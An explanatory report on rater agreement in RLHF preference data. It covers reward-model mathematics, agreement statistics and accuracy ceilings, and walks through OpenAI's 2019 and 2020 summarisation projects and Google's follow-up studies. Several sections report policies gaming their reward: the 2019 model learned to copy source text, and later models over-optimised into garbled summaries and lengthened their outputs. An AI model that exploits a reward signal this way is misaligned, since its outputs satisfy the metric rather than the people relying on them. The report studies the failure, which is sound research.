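# Annotator agreement in preference data and its effect on reward models and RLHF

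## How human choices become a reward, and what agreement measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each output a score. Further training then pushes the language model towards outputs that score well. Developers use RLHF for qualities that they can't check the way a test suite checks a computer program, such as whether a summary is good or a reply is tactful.

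Raters often disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They estimated that their raters made the same choices as the researchers about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Such a figure doesn't reliably show how diligent the raters were or the best score a reward model could reach. The reasons depend on how a choice becomes a score and what an agreement rate counts.

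*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to train simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, before it was applied to chatbots. It is now one of several stages in training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes recipes with many rounds of training, some of which reward correct answers to checkable problems and need no human choices. The book also covers algorithms that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Those algorithms still learn from people's choices, so disagreement affects them too.

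### From a pair of summaries to a trained model

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that 22 people compared two summaries of a Reddit post, and eleven voted for each. The post is from a user who is planning a road trip across the United States and wants advice. In summary A, the user asks whether to revisit childhood memories or see new places. In summary B, the user first asks for the best route, then asks the same question at greater length. The pair comes from the dataset that OpenAI released with the 2020 project.

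Collecting such choices is the first step of RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from several sources, including the model in training, its starting version and the people who wrote the posts, and sent them in pairs to paid raters. Before seeing the post, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. The rater then compared the two on a nine-point scale from confidence in one to confidence in the other. The team trained the reward model only on which summary the rater preferred, without using the strength of the preference. Most pairs went to a single rater because the team preferred more pairs to more votes on each, so a pair with 22 votes is rare.

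The second step fits the reward model. It starts as a language model that can already summarise, with a new output layer that returns one number, r, for a post and a summary. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction.

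In the third step the language model, now called the policy, writes summaries, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scores well. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the post, y the summary, π(y|x) the probability that the policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) the same probability under the starting model. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. Averaged over summaries, it equals β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of distance. It keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

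The strength of the penalty depends on β, which the OpenAI team set at 0.05 for its main runs. At the mathematical optimum of this formula, the policy multiplies the starting odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55–45 split among raters. Dividing it by 0.05 gives 4, and e⁴ is about 55, so a near-even split can multiply the odds of writing the slightly more popular summary by about 55. A real training run may not reach the optimum, but small errors in scores matter because the policy can amplify them.

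### Why divided votes pull the scores together

The reward model learns by minimising a loss, a number that is large when its predictions fit the votes badly. For one vote in favour of A, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). If a share q of the raters chose A, and d stands for the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss over their votes is the cross-entropy

L(d) = −q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − q, so it reaches its minimum where the predicted probability σ(d) equals the vote share q. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a work on image-generating models that also covers RLHF, states more generally that minimising this loss fits the predicted win rates to the win rates in the data.

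If the reward model currently gives A a lead of 1 in the road-trip pair, it predicts a 73% chance that a rater chooses A. Each vote for A pushes the lead up with a force of 0.27, and each vote for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73, because the model gave that vote a lower probability. With eleven votes on each side, the downward push is stronger until the lead shrinks to zero, where the forces cancel. A three-to-one vote would settle at a lead of log 3, about 1.1. Gooding and Mansoor also present a second pair, two summaries of a post about dating a married man, on which all 22 raters chose the same summary. When the vote is unanimous, nothing pushes the lead back down, so it keeps growing for as long as training lasts, though more and more slowly.

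If raters split evenly between two summaries, the reward model minimizes its loss on that pair by giving both the same score. Equal scores mean that these raters as a group prefer neither summary.

Christiano and colleagues added two refinements to handle disagreement. A rater could declare two clips equally good, and the loss then counted half a vote for each. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the clips' predicted rewards are. They added the cap because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is far better, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry formula assigns almost no probability to errors on such lopsided pairs and so produces a very large loss when one occurs. With the cap, a single contrary vote adds at most log 20, or about 3, to the loss.

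All this assumes that the training data preserves the divided votes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained some reward models on one combined label per pair and others on every rater's label as a separate example. Combining the labels can erase the division. If a developer records only the majority label, a 12–10 vote and a 22–0 vote become the same training example, and both push the scores apart without limit. Where each pair has one vote, as in most of OpenAI's data, the averaging happens across pairs instead. If half the raters like short summaries and half like fuller ones, similar pairs will carry opposite labels, and the reward for brevity will be near zero.

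*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons yield a single score that depends on whom the developers asked, which pairs they showed and which loss they chose, as well as on people's preferences, so the score is not a neutral "human preference". For example, a gap of zero between two summaries' scores could mean that 22 people barely care which summary wins, or that two groups of eleven hold firm and opposite views.

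### Vote share, agreement rate and kappa

Vote share is the fraction of raters who prefer a given output in a single pair. In the road-trip case, A's vote share is 50%. The agreement rate is how often, across a dataset, two raters who judge the same pair choose the same output. With two options, raters who click at random agree 50% of the time.

Kappa rescales agreement so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement 1:

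κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement rate of 73%, with chance agreement at 50%, gives a kappa of 0.46. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If two people each mark nine answers in ten as faithful to their source, they would agree 82% of the time even if they assigned the marks at random, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a milder case, in which the four judges were language models. They agreed on faithfulness 84.3% of the time, yet kappa was lower for that measure than for the others. Preference data seldom has this problem because developers can shuffle which output appears first. Each position then wins about half the time, so kappa adds little information to the raw agreement rate.

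Both numbers depend on who does the judging. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs, yet their votes ranked the six competing language models in the same order. This is reassuring if the goal is to rank models, but a reward model learns from the individual pairs, where the groups disagreed.

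A handful of votes is also a poor guide to how people at large would divide. If opinion on a pair is evenly split, three raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time (1/8 for all choosing A plus 1/8 for all choosing B). Out of 10,000 such pairs, about 2,500 would look settled in the dataset. With five raters, the share falls to one in sixteen. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) states the general rule that the average of m raters' votes is an unbiased estimate of the true preference share, with a variance that falls as 1/m. For an evenly split pair, the typical error is 29 percentage points with three votes and still 11 with 22.

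### How accurate a reward model can be

Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the output a human preferred. Because humans disagree, even a perfect reward model must miss some of these pairs, and we should be able to estimate how many from the agreement rate. The derivation below is original to this report. It assumes that raters vote independently, and it defines the better output of a pair as the one most raters would choose.

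Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer the better output. Two raters agree when both choose it or both choose the other one, which happens with probability p² + (1−p)². A perfect reward model always favours the better output, so it matches a single rater with probability p. If every pair is equally hard, 73% agreement means that p is about 0.84, so the perfect model scores 84%. Its score is higher than the raters' agreement with each other because it makes no errors, so it disagrees with a rater only when the rater is wrong.

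The pairs may instead differ in difficulty. If everyone agrees on 46% of them and chooses at random on the other 54%, two raters agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 73% (46% + 27%). The perfect model also gets all of the first group and half of the second, so its ceiling is 73%.

| | All pairs equally hard | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% |
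| Three raters are unanimous | about 60% | about 60% |
| Perfect model matches one rater | 84% | 73% |
| Perfect model matches the majority of three raters | 93% | 73% |
| Majority of three raters matches a fourth | 79% | 73% |

These two populations mark the limits of the ceiling. A pair's margin, m = 2p − 1, runs from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for unanimity. The chance that two raters agree on the pair is (1 + m²)/2, and the perfect model's chance of matching one rater is (1 + m)/2. Since m² never exceeds m, the ceiling cannot fall below the agreement rate, A. And since the average of m cannot exceed the square root of the average of m², the ceiling cannot rise above (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. At 73% agreement, the ceiling can be anywhere between 73% and 84%. From the agreement rate alone, we can't tell whether a reward model with 72% accuracy is almost perfect or has a good deal left to learn.

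A third rater does not settle the question either. With two options, the pairwise agreement rate determines how often all three raters agree, whatever the mix of pairs, as the second row of the table shows. A fourth judge does help. On the part of the data with enough shared comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that replacing one rater's label with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would rise to about 78% if all pairs were equally difficult, and would not rise at all if the data were a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips. This points towards the higher end of the range for that dataset, although the fourth judge was a researcher and may have judged differently from the raters.

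*TripScore* (2025), which concerns judging travel plans, applied a version of the equal-difficulty formula to judgements with three possible answers, where an agreement rate of 71.7% gave a ceiling of 83.9%. The model under test matched human judges 60.3% of the time, and the correction raised this to 68.9% agreement with the supposed true answer. The formula also closely predicted how often all three annotators agreed, which was 59.0%. This check is somewhat informative with three options, but not with two. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) proves a looser bound from the weaker assumption that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. The raters' average accuracy then cannot exceed the square root of their mean agreement, where the mean includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves. For a large group with 73% mean agreement, the bound is about 85%.

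Researchers can also skip the formula and estimate the ceiling by counting votes. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphics, and took the average share of designers on the majority side, 74.1%, as the ceiling for matching a single rater. Small panels inflate this measure. If five designers chose between two graphics at random, an average of 69% would still be on the majority side. The paper's tests confirm that the designers were not choosing at random, but panel size accounts for part of the 74.1%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same problem in emotion labelling by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, using one to compute the ceiling and the other to score the model.

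### Why raters disagree

Nothing so far distinguishes one cause of disagreement from another, and there are at least five:

- A rater misreads a summary or clicks the wrong button, even though one output is plainly better.
- The two outputs are so close in quality that a passing impression decides between them.
- The instructions leave a trade-off open, as OpenAI's did when they listed qualities such as clarity, accuracy and brevity and conceded that no firm rule existed for weighing them.
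- Raters want different things, whether in matters of taste, such as how much detail a summary should carry, or in matters of value.
- A rater has no settled opinion to report; Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, argues that preferences drift during and after labelling and change with the framing of the question.

The first is ordinary noise. But when two responses are close in quality, a divided vote is informative because it reflects the small gap between them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models this with simulated raters whose chance of labelling a pair correctly is σ(β · gap). Here β represents how careful the raters are and is unrelated to the β in the drift penalty. Labels are random at β = 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. For any β in between, pairs with similar scores get the most wrong labels.

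The causes of disagreement are hard to identify from the votes alone. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same overall disagreement can come from random ratings, from a weak preference that everyone shares, or from groups with consistent but incompatible tastes. Low agreement also does not prove that raters were lazy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that when most comparisons are close calls, high-effort and low-effort raters produce labels that look statistically similar, so an employer would have to audit many answers to tell the two kinds of rater apart.

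The form of the question also matters. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses twice, once by choosing the better response and once by scoring each response from 1 to 5. Two students judged each pair, and they could answer "no preference". Agreement was only slightly higher for direct choices, which matched 59% of the time (kappa 0.40), than for the preferences implied by the scores, which matched 54% of the time (kappa 0.38). *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied expert judgements of aesthetic quality, did find an advantage for choices. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items singly. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results do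 not directly contradict each other. The more telling result in Dsouza and Kovatchev is that the strongly disputed items under the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter, although the same students judged the same responses.

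## OpenAI's two summarisation projects, 2019 and 2020

OpenAI first trained a summariser from human preferences in 2019. Raters overwhelmingly preferred its summaries to ones written by people, but OpenAI's researchers read the same summaries and disagreed with the raters. In the second project, in 2020, raters agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time.

### Raters reward copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage of fiction, in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and two involved summarising Reddit posts or news articles. Raters recruited through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four outputs for each prompt, so that reading a long post once yielded more than one comparison.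 The researchers modelled the probability of a rater choosing an output as e^r for that output divided by the sum of e^r over all four, where r is the reward model's score. With only two outputs, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the style tasks, after 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model to the untrained one 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons, and the results looked even better. A majority of three raters preferred the model's summary to the human-written reference summary on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

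The model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. People rarely do this when they summarise. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that about 99% of the sentences in the Reddit reference summaries and 97% in the news ones were new. Raters preferred a simple copy of the source's first three sentences to the trained model's summary on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

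Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the copying model was accurate on 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles. A model trained to imitate the reference summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names. The copying model also skipped greetings. It reproduced the first three words of a post 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The untrained model skipped greetings too, though, so this is weak evidence that the reward model had learned anything subtler than to favour copied text.

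Ziegler and colleagues consider two explanations for the raters' preference for copied text. The first is that the instructions didn't mention copying but told raters to penalise information that wasn't in the source, so copying was the easiest way to be accurate. This can't fully explain the preference, because the researchers found the reference summaries accurate as well, and better at conveying the overall message. The second explanation is that raters can check for copied text very quickly, which would lead them to a rule of thumb that OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it".

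The team collected labels online, which made this hard to catch. Raters judged outputs from the policy while it was still training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times as labels came in. Scale typically had about half an hour to return a label. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's labels, and the team often noticed a fall in data quality only after a training run had finished.

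Scale tested its raters with benchmark items. A small trusted group labelled many examples, and Scale kept those on which several of them agreed. It mixed these items in with the real work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This selected people who agreed with the trusted group, so if that group had used the copying shortcut, the test would have favoured freelancers who used it too. The benchmark items also came from the untrained model, so they no longer looked like the rest of the work once the policy had begun to copy. Scale sometimes checked answers against a few of the researchers' own labels, but this was not its main safeguard.

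### Agreement on the wrong target

After the project, the researchers measured agreement on 100 questions for each of two tasks. Five raters and two researchers had answered every question. With four options, two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. The last row of the table is a calculation that does not appear in the paper.

| Agreement on the best of four | Cheerful style | Reddit summaries |
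|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| A researcher and a rater, if raters were only noisier | 47% | 52% |

The calculation assumes that everyone is looking for the same thing, and that each person recognises the best output with some probability and otherwise guesses. Kappa for any two people is then the product of their probabilities, so kappa between a researcher and a rater should be the geometric mean of the kappas within the two groups. For Reddit summaries that is √(0.48 × 0.28), or about 0.37, which corresponds to 52% agreement.

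On the style task, the raters seem to have applied the researchers' standard less reliably, since the predicted agreement of 47% is close to the observed 44%. On Reddit summaries, their agreement with the researchers was 14 points lower than carelessness alone would explain, and lower than their agreement with one another. We would expect this if the raters shared a standard that the researchers didn't hold.

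The evidence is suggestive but not firm. Agreement between researchers and raters on Reddit summaries is 46% in the body of the paper but 38% in its appendix. The body's figures for both tasks match the appendix's figures for pairs of raters, so a mix-up of rows seems likely. If the body is right, though, the shortfall shrinks to about 6 points. The questions also used outputs from the untrained model, which seldom copied whole sentences, so the two groups may have disagreed about more than copying.

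A made-up example shows how a shortcut can raise agreement. Suppose careful readers prefer a good paraphrase to a copied summary by 80 to 20. Two careful readers then agree 68% of the time. If nine in ten judgements instead come from people who always pick the copied summary, the copy gets 92% of the votes and agreement rises to 85%. A majority vote among three raters then picks the copy 98% of the time. Extra votes make this shared mistake look more certain, whereas they would tend to cancel mistakes that raters made independently.

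For the same reason, the 96% win rate was poor evidence of quality. It came from the same pool of raters that had supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that the policy has learned what the raters reward. They also doubted that averaging more labels would solve the practical problems of an ambiguous task, and proposed asking raters the easier question of what is wrong with a summary. Raters who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that the faults each of them found are real.

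### What OpenAI changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, began by settling whose judgement counted. They defined a good summary as one that the researchers themselves would judge good, and hired raters because they couldn't make tens of thousands of comparisons on their own. A rater's agreement with the researchers was therefore the measure of accuracy from the outset. They built the labelling process around it:

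1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, talked through disagreements with a few hired raters, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group.
2. New raters went through paid training on a common set of summaries. On some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who passed a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers.
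3. Raters worked through large batches, recording their choices on the nine-point confidence scale. Between batches, the team retrained the reward model on all the labels so far. The first reward model used about 10,800 comparisons and the last about 65,000.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The team used these to measure agreement and showed raters the cases on which they had differed.
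5. The researchers occasionally did the same comparisons. This let them calibrate the confidence scale for each rater by finding the level above which that person's choices matched theirs 80% of the time on average.

Collecting labels in batches solved the timing problem of 2019, because the team could examine labels before training on them. OpenAI also changed how it worked with raters. It says it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. This gave raters less reason to take shortcuts, although the speed requirement still gave them some. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and on video calls. The team dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether standards were drifting, it included comparisons between the same baseline model and the reference summaries in most batches, and found that raters' preference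 between them stayed roughly constant.

### Researchers disagree as much as before

On summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter baseline model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). These figures are too close to tell which rate is higher. Across the training data as a whole, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time.

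In 2019 people chose from four summaries and in 2020 from two, so the raw agreement percentages aren't comparable, but kappa allows a rough comparison. Between researchers, kappa was 0.48 on Reddit summaries in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, so they disagreed with each other about as much as before. Between researchers and raters, it rose from 0.17 to 0.54, using the appendix figure for 2019. The models and the summaries had changed too, but agreement rose only where raters were involved, which suggests that the raters had moved closer to the researchers' standard.

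Agreement also depended heavily on which summaries were compared. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a baseline model's summary and the reference summary. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%.

The last figure shows that discussion resolved most of these disagreements, but it doesn't measure reliability in the same sense, because the researchers were no longer judging independently. One researcher may have missed an error that the other spotted, or the two may have settled on a way of weighing one fault against another. Both would raise agreement, but only catching a missed error would make the label more correct.

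Stiennon and colleagues print an example of such a trade-off, a pair of summaries that divided the raters. In the original post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A covers both worries but claims that she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. Summary B is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The instructions ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy but gave no firm rule for trading them off, so careful raters could choose either summary.

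### Discarding doubtful labels doesn't help

The team had a confidence rating on the labels and an agreement score for each rater, and it tried using them to filter out the least reliable data. Filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but keeping them was still better than omitting them. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The paper gives no figures for these tests, so the size of the loss is unknown.

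A rough calculation suggests why. A label's usefulness for fitting scores grows approximately with the square of its margin (0 for a coin flip, 1 for certainty). The least proficient raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and the most proficient about 85% of the time on the easiest. Treating those rates as accuracies gives margins of 0.3 and 0.7. Five or six of the weaker labels are then about as useful as one of the stronger, so discarding the weaker ones still loses information. Low-confidence labels are probably also concentrated on close pairs, where they help the reward model learn which summaries deserve similar scores.

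The team had already trained its raters and dismissed the worst of them, so the filters removed people from a group that had passed a stricter test. The result is therefore weak evidence about datasets full of careless or dishonest answers, and it doesn't show that rater quality is unimportant.

To label more pairs, Stiennon and colleagues also usually collected only one label for each, even though the most common label among three matched the researchers' label 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label.

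The 77% is close to the 78% expected if all pairs were equally hard and raters erred independently. Under those assumptions, taking the majority of three raters multiplies the kappa between raters and researchers by (3 − κ)/2, where κ is the raters' kappa with one another. Here κ is 0.44, so the multiplier is 1.28, and kappa with researchers rises from 0.44 to 0.56, which corresponds to 78% agreement.

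The paper's appendices contain more figures of this kind. In some, the judge is another rater instead of a researcher, which removes the concern that raters and researchers apply different standards. The final column below applies the formula to each case. If every pair were either unanimous or a coin flip, the expected figure would be the same as in the "one rater" column.

| Summaries compared | Judge | Agrees with one rater | Agrees with the majority | Predicted if pairs are equally hard |
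|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, shared training pairs | Researcher | 72% | 77% | 78% |
| Reddit, 1.3B baseline | Researcher | 77.7% | 84.4% ± 3.3 | 86.4% |
| Reddit, 1.3B baseline | Another rater | 68.6% | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 74.4% |
| Reddit, 6.7B baseline | Another rater | 70.8% | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 76.9% |
| Reddit, 6.7B after RLHF | Another rater | 60.4% | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 64.5% |
| News, 6.7B baseline | Another rater | 66.9% | 74.5% ± 6.8 | 72.5% |

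All six gains are positive, and most are close to the prediction for equally hard pairs. The first three rows are the strongest evidence, since the errors in the last two are as large as the gains. Together, the gains make it unlikely that disagreement in this dataset came mainly from pairs on which raters chose at random. Much of it came from pairs where raters generally favoured one summary but individuals sometimes chose the other.

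The inference has limits. Pairs differ in difficulty, as the range from 65% to 80% among researchers shows, and a moderate spread would lower the predicted gain by only a point or so, too little to detect here. Some of the majorities included more than three raters, which the formula ignores. Pairs with several votes may not be typical of the rest. Raters who had received the same training may share some errors, and adding votes would not reveal them. A gain from voting shows that raters' mistakes are partly independent, but not that they are applying the right criteria, and the 2019 raters might well have produced such a gain too.

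Even so, OpenAI's choice makes sense. If a majority of three has 1.28 times the margin of a single label, it is worth about 1.28², or 1.6, single labels but costs as much as three. If the aim is to train one reward model, spending the same money on single labels for three different pairs is nearly twice as productive. The team also trained reward models of several sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling the size of the model added about 1.8. Cutting the dataset to a third to triple the votes would therefore lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, before counting any benefit from cleaner labels.

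The decision also shaped later research, because Google's experiment with agreement uses the dataset that OpenAI released. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 system with open models and documented the data in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). The public training file holds 92,858 comparisons, more than the 64,832 that the original paper describes. Confidence ratings are optional in the training file but always present in the validation file. The training pairs come from 47 combinations of summary sources and the validation pairs from 241, so reward-model accuracy on the validation file partly measures how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of summary.

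### How good the reward model was, and where it failed

The larger of OpenAI's two main reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with a single rater 70.8% of the time on Reddit summaries from the small baseline model. Two raters agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. The reward model could agree with a rater more often than a second rater did because it averages over thousands of judgements.

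The team also tested the reward model on news articles, although all its training labels concerned Reddit posts. It matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues describe this as nearly matching the agreement between raters. However, the 66.9% figure has an error of 4.3 points, and with agreement at that level a perfect model could score anywhere from 67% to 79%. Always choosing the longer summary matches raters 62.4% of the time on the same articles, about four points less than the reward model.

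Length mattered on Reddit too. When raters made small edits to improve summaries, the reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of cases in which a separate group of people preferred it. For edits that shortened the summary, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. Raters only slightly favoured length, choosing the longer summary 54% to 57% of the time on most sets of Reddit summaries. Yet OpenAI reports that the trained models came to write the longest summaries allowed. Adjusting for length lowered the larger model's win rate against the reference summaries from 70% to 65%.

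Even 70% is far below the 96% of 2019, but it is more believable because the researchers had checked the raters' choices against their own. The length adjustment also suggests that most of the advantage was real. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of its comparisons with the reference summaries, while a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, won 43%.

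The reward model became less accurate as the policy improved. It matched raters 62.3% of the time on summaries from the trained 6.7-billion-parameter policy, down from 70.8% on the small baseline's summaries. Raters also agreed with each other less often on the trained policy's summaries, about 60% of the time. A well-trained policy writes similar summaries, so the reward model has to distinguish between closer pairs when its scores are being used to train the policy.

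Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different penalty for drifting from the starting model, and asked raters to compare the results with the reference summaries. Mild training improved the summaries. With more training, raters liked them less even as the predicted reward rose, and eventually higher predicted reward went with worse summaries, a problem known as over-optimisation. One over-optimised policy summarised a 28-year-old's post about taking up gymnastics with text beginning "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and it used the same strange vocabulary for other posts. It had drifted to a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 to 18 for the final policies.

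The reward model failed here because its training data contained nothing like the gymnastics summary. Stiennon and colleagues blame the model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of summaries it learned from. Disagreement among raters probably wasn't the cause, since almost anyone would reject the gymnastics summary next to an ordinary one. High agreement on the pairs that raters saw doesn't prevent errors on pairs they never saw, though the KL penalty and fresh batches of summaries from newer policies both help.

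### What the two projects leave tangled

Better rater management cannot be credited with the whole improvement between 2019 and 2020, because too much else changed. The models grew from 774 million parameters to as many as 6.7 billion, and raters chose from two summaries instead of four. The instructions became more detailed. Stiennon and colleagues also limited the reference summaries they trained on to between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and modified the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

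Of the changes between the two projects, the model's starting point is the hardest to rule out as a cause of the reduced copying. In 2020 the policy started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. The main models of 2019 had not, but Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version that had. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, even though its labels came from the same kind of raters who had rewarded copying elsewhere. In 2020 the larger policy copied slightly less from Reddit posts than its own starting model did: 46% of the adjacent word pairs in its summaries also appeared in the post, compared with 49% for the starting model. Better labels may have contributed to that reduction, but a different starting point could have produced much of the same change. Neither project trained the same model on both kinds of label, which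 would have settled the question.

The effects of the labelling changes are also hard to separate. The team introduced onboarding, feedback, hourly pay and slower batches together, and the paper doesn't report results with any one of them left out. It also doesn't describe a test of the rating website, which the team built itself.

In a later pilot at Google, *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) studied six in-house raters who had judged summaries for at least six months. With their usual tool, the raters picked the best of five summaries. The researchers then interviewed them about the tool's shortcomings and designed a replacement with more readable text and a highlighter. Clicking a word highlighted every occurrence in the article and the summaries, so that raters could check overlap faster. For each tool, three raters judged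 each of 500 documents.

Average kappa fell from 0.59 with the old tool to 0.46 with the new one. (The pairwise values in the paper average slightly less, 0.57 and 0.44, but the gap is the same.) The highlighter may not have caused the drop, because the task changed at the same time. Instead of picking one winner, raters now ranked as many of the top summaries as they wished, which took more time and thought. They were also new to the tool, after months of practice with the old one. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop.

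The records of who used the highlighter are inconclusive. The one rater who never used it was also the only one whose average agreement with colleagues did not fall; it rose from 0.44 to 0.46. But that rater had started with the lowest agreement of the six, and the heaviest user, who highlighted 509 words, lost less than the other four. All six told the researchers in writing that the highlighter was useful, but Gooding and colleagues suspect that people who depend on the researchers for work may feel obliged to praise a new tool. How often raters changed their top choice before submitting it was more informative, because it was significantly related to whether they would agree with the others.

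## Google's experiment with summaries sorted by agreement

The 22 raters split eleven to eleven over the two summaries of the road-trip post, but all of them preferred the same summary of the post about dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor, two researchers at Google, use these pairs to argue that agreement largely reflects the quality gap, meaning how much better one output is than the other. Almost everyone picks a summary that is plainly better, but raters split when the two are about equally good. A developer who keeps only high-agreement pairs therefore removes close comparisons, as well as careless answers, from the reward model's training data.

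Under the Bradley–Terry model, the votes give rough estimates of the gap in each pair. If fewer than 87% of raters preferred the better summary, a 22–0 vote would occur less than 5% of the time, so the gap in the married-man pair is probably at least 1.9. The 11–11 vote fits any gap between about −0.8 and 0.8. These estimates assume that everyone judges by the same scale, which wouldn't be true if the raters were split into two camps with opposite tastes.

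Other evidence supports the link between agreement and the quality gap. In OpenAI's 2020 project, researchers agreed with each other more often when they compared a model's summary with a human-written one than when they compared two summaries from the same model. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to estimate the quality gap in each of 512 pairs of chatbot replies, then asked GPT-4 to choose between the replies 12 times. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, and for less than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. But this measures GPT-4's consistency, which may differ from how much 12 people would agree. *Diverging Preferences* also found that reward models predict similar gaps for contested and high-agreement pairs, so a predicted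 gap is a poor substitute for annotators' votes.

If the quality gap does drive agreement, developers could save money. Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating and labeling pairs with a large gap automatically and keeping human raters for the close ones.

### Four training sets of equal size

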